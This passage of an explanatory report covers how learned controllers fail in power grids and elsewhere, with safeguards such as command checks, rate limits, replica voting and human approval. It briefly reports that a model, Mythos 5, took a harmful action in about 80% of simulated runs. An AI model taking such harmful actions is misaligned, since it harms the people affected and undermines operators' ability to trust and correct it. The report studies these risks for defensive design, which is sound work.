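Some learned systems do stop when they are unsure. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

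The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

Each car's request for help was reasonable by itself, but all the cars had the same rule and met the same problem at once. This was a common-mode failure in which the controllers went silent. Suppose 50 remote workers each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they handle 25 a minute. If 1,500 cars ask at about the same time, the last one waits an hour. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car.

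Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the cars could not have received any remote help if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications.

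Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts to help them cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce stalling, but a car that requests help less often will also act on more of its own mistakes. Operating experience can push designers towards controllers that act, because stalled cars draw complaints while wrong actions that happen to do no harm may go unnoticed.

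### Are the errors scattered or systematic?

As with the inverters that shared a wrong setting, systematic errors add up across many devices, while random ones partly cancel out. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

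Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right order is 100 MW, and a controller's orders average 110 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The squared bias and the variance are both 100, so the incoherence is 50%.

On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

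Their tasks had clear right answers, and they warn that bias could dominate when designers specify the training goal badly. The models they tested were also older than those in Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 took the harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs, which looks more like a systematic tendency than random variation.

Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did this more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

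Agreement doesn't always mean a shared mistake. Trashchenkov's three main agents all made the same mistake on one battery-scheduling task. On another task, all three located a fault in the same place, but the error was in the program that graded them.

When a controller coordinates many devices, even a small systematic error can matter more than all the random error. If it sends orders to 1,000 batteries with a typical error of 0.1 MW each, the total is typically wrong by about 3 MW when the errors are independent and unbiased, and by 100 MW when they are identical. At 90% incoherence, a tenth of the squared error is systematic, which is enough to make the total wrong by about 32 MW.

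This calculation assumes that the scattered errors are independent across batteries. Hägele and colleagues measured scatter between repeated runs of a model, not between batteries. If a coordinator calculates all 1,000 orders in a single run, a random mistake in that run can affect every battery in the same direction. The coordinator's errors would look random over a year of operation, but each one could still be a common-mode failure.

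## Which safeguards contain a misoperating controller, and at what cost?

Existing grid protections can absorb many wrong commands, usually by disconnecting some customers. Additional safeguards can stop a wrong command before it reaches the equipment. The equipment then receives no command, as if the controller were silent, so these safeguards help only where the grid can manage for a while without one. They also block some correct commands, which does the most harm in an emergency.

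### How large a wrong command can a grid absorb?

Researchers have mostly studied how safeguards contain a misoperating controller by looking at sudden changes in demand. Internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers could all switch on together if an attacker or a faulty coordinator sent them the same order. Relays and load shedding react to the resulting frequency, voltage and current, so they work the same way whoever sent the order.

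A 2018 study found that increases in demand could cause large blackouts. In a model of the Polish grid with data from 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and an outage affecting 86% of the load. With data from 2004, the same rise tripped one line and caused no outage. In a nine-bus model of western North America, a 30% rise disconnected every generator.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, disputed these results. They used a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and about 82,000 MW of load, and they included the relays and load shedding that the earlier simulations had left out or simplified. They spread each change in demand evenly over the grid:

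- **A 1% rise.** The frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 hertz. No line became overloaded and no protection acted.
- **A 10% rise.** Load shedding disconnected 5% of the load after about 2.5 seconds, and the flows returned roughly to their earlier values.
- **A 30% rise.** Load shedding disconnected up to 25% of the load. The frequencies of different regions drifted apart, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the grid splitting into islands, but no generator disconnected.
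- **A 30% drop.** Relays disconnected a quarter of the generation, and the frequency returned to nearly 60 hertz.

None of these cases ended in a blackout, but in the 10% case the protection cut off about 4,100 MW of customer load.

### Why the simulations disagree

Huang and colleagues modeled a 15% increase in demand on the same nine-bus grid in three ways and got very different results. A calculation of the final power flows alone predicted the loss of one line. A dynamic simulation without load shedding predicted a complete blackout, because the frequency stayed below 58 hertz for two seconds and all three generators disconnected. With load shedding included, the grid lost 15% of its load but kept every line and generator.

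The treatment of overloaded lines matters too. The 2018 study removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its capacity. Huang and colleagues gave each relay a delay that shortens as the overload grows:

$$T = 0.05 \times \frac{0.14}{(I/2I_{\max})^{0.02} - 1}\ \text{seconds}$$

where $I$ is the current and $I_{\max}$ is the line's limit. A line at 2.2 times its limit trips after 3.7 seconds and one at three times its limit after 0.9 seconds. Below twice the limit, the relay never trips, so load shedding often has time to relieve the overload first. This rule may be too generous. The three lines whose loss led to the 2003 blackout were all within their limits when they sagged into trees.

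The two sides also disagreed about the N-1 criterion. The 2018 study argued that planning for the loss of a generator doesn't prepare a grid for a rise in demand, because the power takes different routes. Huang and colleagues replied that an evenly spread 1% rise in demand is unlikely to increase most flows by more than 1%. They added that Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 MW. They suggested that a grid that collapses after such a small change was not N-1 secure to begin with.

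Huang and colleagues' argument is convincing when changes are evenly spread and protection works. But Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, found that protection fails much more often when the change is concentrated in a few places. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result could fail if a relay is badly set, and the solar disturbances in California and Texas show that many devices can have bad settings at once.

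Two newer studies give very different impressions of how serious a 2% or 3% disturbance is. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) models Great Britain as 36 zones with about 40,000 MW of demand. A sudden rise of 1,027 MW in a zone near London, or 2.6% of national demand, was just enough to trigger automatic load shedding. The grid then disconnected 5% of its load and recovered. With 500 MW of fast-acting batteries, the threshold rose to 1,541 MW. These thresholds are consistent with the North American results, in which load shedding started somewhere between a 1% and a 10% rise.

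*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studied disturbances from data centres. In a 9,241-bus model of the European grid, a local disturbance equal to 2% of the load set off a 13-stage cascade.

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 study, Polish grid | 1% rise everywhere | 263 lines lost; outage affecting 86% of load |
| Huang and colleagues, North American grid | 10% rise everywhere | 5% of load disconnected; no blackout |
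| Maksud and Lakshminarayana, Great Britain | 2.6% rise in one zone | 5% of load disconnected; no blackout |
| Ji and colleagues, European grid | Local disturbance of 2% | 1,238 lines and about 81% of load lost |

Ji and colleagues call such cascades extreme simulated cases and found that small changes in the starting conditions could greatly change the outcome. The nine-bus example shows that the rules for tripping lines and shedding load can determine whether a disturbance fades or ends in a blackout. The European result therefore supports the claim that a 2% disturbance could cause a huge cascade more strongly than the claim that it usually would.

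Grid operators can also prepare for a sudden change in demand. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* presents two algorithms that choose generator outputs so that such a change would not immediately overload any line. Route Fifty (2019) reports that protecting a 39-bus test grid against a 9% rise in demand could increase operating costs by about 6%. Operators would pay this every day, even if no harmful change ever came, but the method doesn't require anyone to recognise a wrong command.

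### Turning a wrong command into silence

Several safeguards act on the command itself. They work best in the receiving equipment or in a separate system, because a coordinator that could change its own limits might remove them by mistake.

**Limits on size and rate.** In the earlier example of 1,000 batteries wrongly ordered to charge, the grid was suddenly 2,000 MW short, about twice the shortage that triggered load shedding in the British model without batteries. If each battery can change its output by only 0.1 MW a minute, the full change of 2 MW takes 20 minutes. Operators who cut off the coordinator after five minutes would face a shortage of 500 MW, and generators would have had time to respond.

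The British simulations support rate limits. When the 1,541 MW rise came in three steps over five seconds instead of all at once, the frequency took 85 seconds to reach the load-shedding threshold instead of 28. The slower change gave the grid more time but did not remove the shortage. An 881 MW rise, spread out in the same way, no longer took the frequency outside its normal range. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest building such delays into smart devices.

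Limits also have to cover the total effect of repeated commands. MCAS could move the aircraft's tail by only 2.5 degrees at a time, but it could do so repeatedly.

**A check against a power-flow model.** A separate program can test a command before the equipment carries it out:

1. It takes the latest estimate of the state of the grid.
2. It adds the proposed command and recalculates the flows.
3. It compares every flow and voltage with its limit, and repeats the calculation for the loss of each important line or generator.
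4. It passes the command on if all the results are acceptable. Otherwise it rejects the command, and the equipment keeps its present setting.

This would stop an order that overloads a line because of a mistake in the coordinator's reasoning. It would not stop an order based on false data if the checker used the same data. In the earlier example, where false readings led the dispatch program to overload a 100 MW line, a checker with the same readings would calculate a flow of exactly 100 MW and approve the order. A checker with its own meter on the line would measure 100 MW before the order, not the 85 MW in the coordinator's data, and could reject the order.

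A fixed list of forbidden commands is simpler but less reliable, because the same command can help in one situation and do harm in another. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025), Tackett, Francis and colleagues simulated two attacks on a 14-bus grid. Disconnecting the load at bus 6 ended one attack but made the other worse.

Independent protection, such as a relay with its own sensor, can disconnect equipment regardless of the coordinator's commands. In tests by Katuri and colleagues, a relay limited the damage from a false set-point to one solar plant. The grid still lost that plant's output, and if many plants received the same false set-point, their relays might disconnect them all at once. This safeguard also depends on the coordinator being unable to change the relay's settings.

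**Time-outs and local fallback settings.** Each command can carry an expiry time so that the equipment ignores it if it arrives too late. A similar check just before use might have prevented the AWS failure, in which a program applied an outdated plan. Equipment can also switch to a local setting when no new command has arrived for a set time.

The fallback setting should be chosen as carefully as the time-out. If the same batteries all stopped supplying power when their time-outs expired, the grid would lose 1,000 MW at once. Reducing their output over ten minutes would limit the loss to 100 MW a minute. Batteries that adjusted their output to the local frequency might do better, because they would keep supporting the grid during a shortage.

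Time-outs don't protect against a coordinator that sends a new wrong order every few seconds, because each order resets the timer. Other checks have to reject the orders first. If rejected orders don't reset the timer, the time-out can then handle the coordinator like a silent one.

### Voting among several controllers

Another approach is to run several copies, or replicas, of a controller and act only on commands that enough of them agree on. One spare machine for each possible crash is enough to keep a replica running, but agreeing on a single sequence of commands takes more machines. Without them, two parts of the group might issue conflicting commands, because the working replicas have no reliable way to distinguish a halted replica from a slow one.

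Under the usual assumptions, which allow messages to be delayed unpredictably, agreement takes 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f crashes and 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults. For f = 1, this works as follows:

- **One crash, three replicas.** A decision needs two votes. Any two pairs drawn from three replicas have at least one member in common, and that member won't support two conflicting decisions.
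- **One Byzantine fault, four replicas.** A decision needs three votes, because the faulty replica may never answer. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one honest replica belongs to both groups and prevents a conflict.

Three replicas are not enough for a Byzantine fault. The group would have to decide after two votes, and two pairs might have only the faulty replica in common. It could vote with one partner to open a breaker and with the other to keep it closed. In general, two groups of 2f + 1 drawn from 3f + 1 replicas share at least

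$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

members, one more than the number that may be faulty.

*Network-Attack-Resilient Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Tantillo and colleagues, 2018) describes Spire, an open-source power grid control system from Johns Hopkins University. Four replicas of the controller would be enough to tolerate one compromised replica, but Spire's basic version has six so that it can still do so while another restarts from a clean copy. Field equipment acts on an order only if at least two replicas support it, so at least one uncompromised replica must agree. To survive the loss of a whole control site as well, the designers proposed 12 replicas at four sites.

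In a 2017 exercise, professional testers broke into a conventional commercial control system but could not disrupt Spire. The developers also tested Spire at a power plant in Hawaii in 2018. These tests are good evidence that voting can protect a control system from an intruder who takes over one computer, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that every replica makes.

Spire compiles its program differently for each replica, so that one method of intrusion is less likely to work on all of them. But the replicas still run the same logic on the same measurements. Six copies of TenneT's balancing controller would have agreed on the wrong order, because all would have used the frozen reading.

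Copies of one AI model are also prone to common-mode failure. Suppose each of four replicas gives a wrong order 1% of the time, and a wrong order gets through if at least two replicas give it. If the errors are independent, this happens at most 0.06% of the time. If a tenth of each replica's errors come from a cause that affects all four, the figure rises to about 0.15%. If all the errors are shared, it is 1%, the same as for a single replica.

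Different models are better than copies of one model, but they often make the same mistakes, as the earlier studies of language models found. They may also disagree when all of them are right. Three good controllers might order 96, 100 and 103 MW, and a system that required identical orders would do nothing. Taking the middle value avoids this and still excludes one extreme order, but it can't correct an error that two of the three share.

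### When the check blocks the right command

Every check on commands will sometimes pass a harmful command and sometimes block a correct one, and a stricter setting usually reduces the first mistake but increases the second. Suppose a coordinator sends 10 harmful commands a year, each of which would cut off 200 MW of customers, and 20 correct emergency commands, each of which prevents a loss of 500 MW. Blocking a routine command does almost no harm, because the coordinator can send another a few minutes later.

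| Check | Harmful commands stopped | Emergency commands blocked | Loss from harmful commands (MW) | Loss from blocked commands (MW) | Total for the year (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 20 | 3,000 | 3,020 |

The loose check removes nearly two-thirds of the loss. The strict check stops almost every harmful command but leaves customers worse off than they would be with no check, because it blocks six emergency commands a year, compared with one for the loose check.

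The percentages for the strict check are close to those Tackett and colleagues measured. They trained a neural network to predict whether disconnecting a load would stabilise a 14-bus grid under attack. At a cautious setting, the network recognised 99% of the harmful disconnections but only 68% of the helpful ones. It therefore approved about 20 of the 1,962 harmful disconnections in the test and rejected about 190 of the 599 helpful ones.

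Tackett and colleagues chose this setting because they considered approving a harmful disconnection much worse than missing a helpful one. That makes sense if several disconnections would help, since the operator needs only one, but it is a bad choice if the network rejects the only one that would work. The results come from simulated attacks, and the researchers discarded runs in which the simulation broke down, so performance on a real grid could be worse.

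Emergency commands are especially likely to fail a check because they tend to be large, fast and unusual. A limit of 500 MW per order would have blocked the load shedding that could have prevented the 2003 blackout. The rate limit of 0.1 MW a minute in the battery example has the same drawback, because a 1 MW battery would need ten minutes to reach full power, and some British batteries have to do so within one second of a frequency change.

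One solution is to apply the limit only to the coordinator's orders and let each battery respond freely to the frequency it measures itself. Relaxing the coordinator's limits during an emergency is riskier, because a learned controller is then most likely to face conditions unlike its training data, which makes its orders less reliable.

### What the official guidance recommends

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

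It recommends many of the safeguards described above. Operators should set safe bounds for equipment and define when a poorly performing AI system must hand over to a system without AI. They should be able to return any process to conventional automation or manual control, and to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They should also test the AI away from live equipment first, and record its inputs and outputs.

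The agencies advise limiting AI systems that actively control equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems caused by such a system can grow before operators notice them. They also recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Operators would need this comparison to choose between the loose and strict checks. The guidance leaves the choice of thresholds to each operator.

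NERC's latest guidance concerns AI mainly as a source of demand. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reports that NERC has issued its planned alert on large computing loads, which requires companies to implement seven actions. The stated reason is that large loads have dropped or oscillated within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a separate, voluntary NERC guideline from May 2026 on the risks of large new loads. Better models and protection for data centres would help a grid survive a sudden change in demand, whether a voltage dip or a wrong command caused it. But they would not check an AI coordinator's commands.

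### Do people catch wrong advice?

Human approval is also a check on commands, but experiments suggest that it often fails when the advice comes from a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave wrong advice, volunteers followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it. When the aid failed to report an event, they were also more likely to miss it than volunteers who worked without the aid.

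Experience helps people resist wrong automated advice, but not enough to be a reliable safeguard. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group chose correctly 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

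People may be no more sceptical of machines in an emergency than at other times. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide 26 volunteers. All 26 followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

None of these experiments involved grid operators, who have more training for their task than the volunteers had. But an operator who had to approve a coordinator's order every five minutes would see 288 a day, nearly all of them correct, and might stop examining them closely. Approval is more useful if the operator has separate measurements and enough time to compare them with the order, but operators had only 24 seconds in the last phase of the Iberian blackout.

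Reliance on automation can also weaken manual operation as a fallback. CISA warns that operators may lose the skills to run equipment without AI, such as those Ukraine's crews relied on in 2015.
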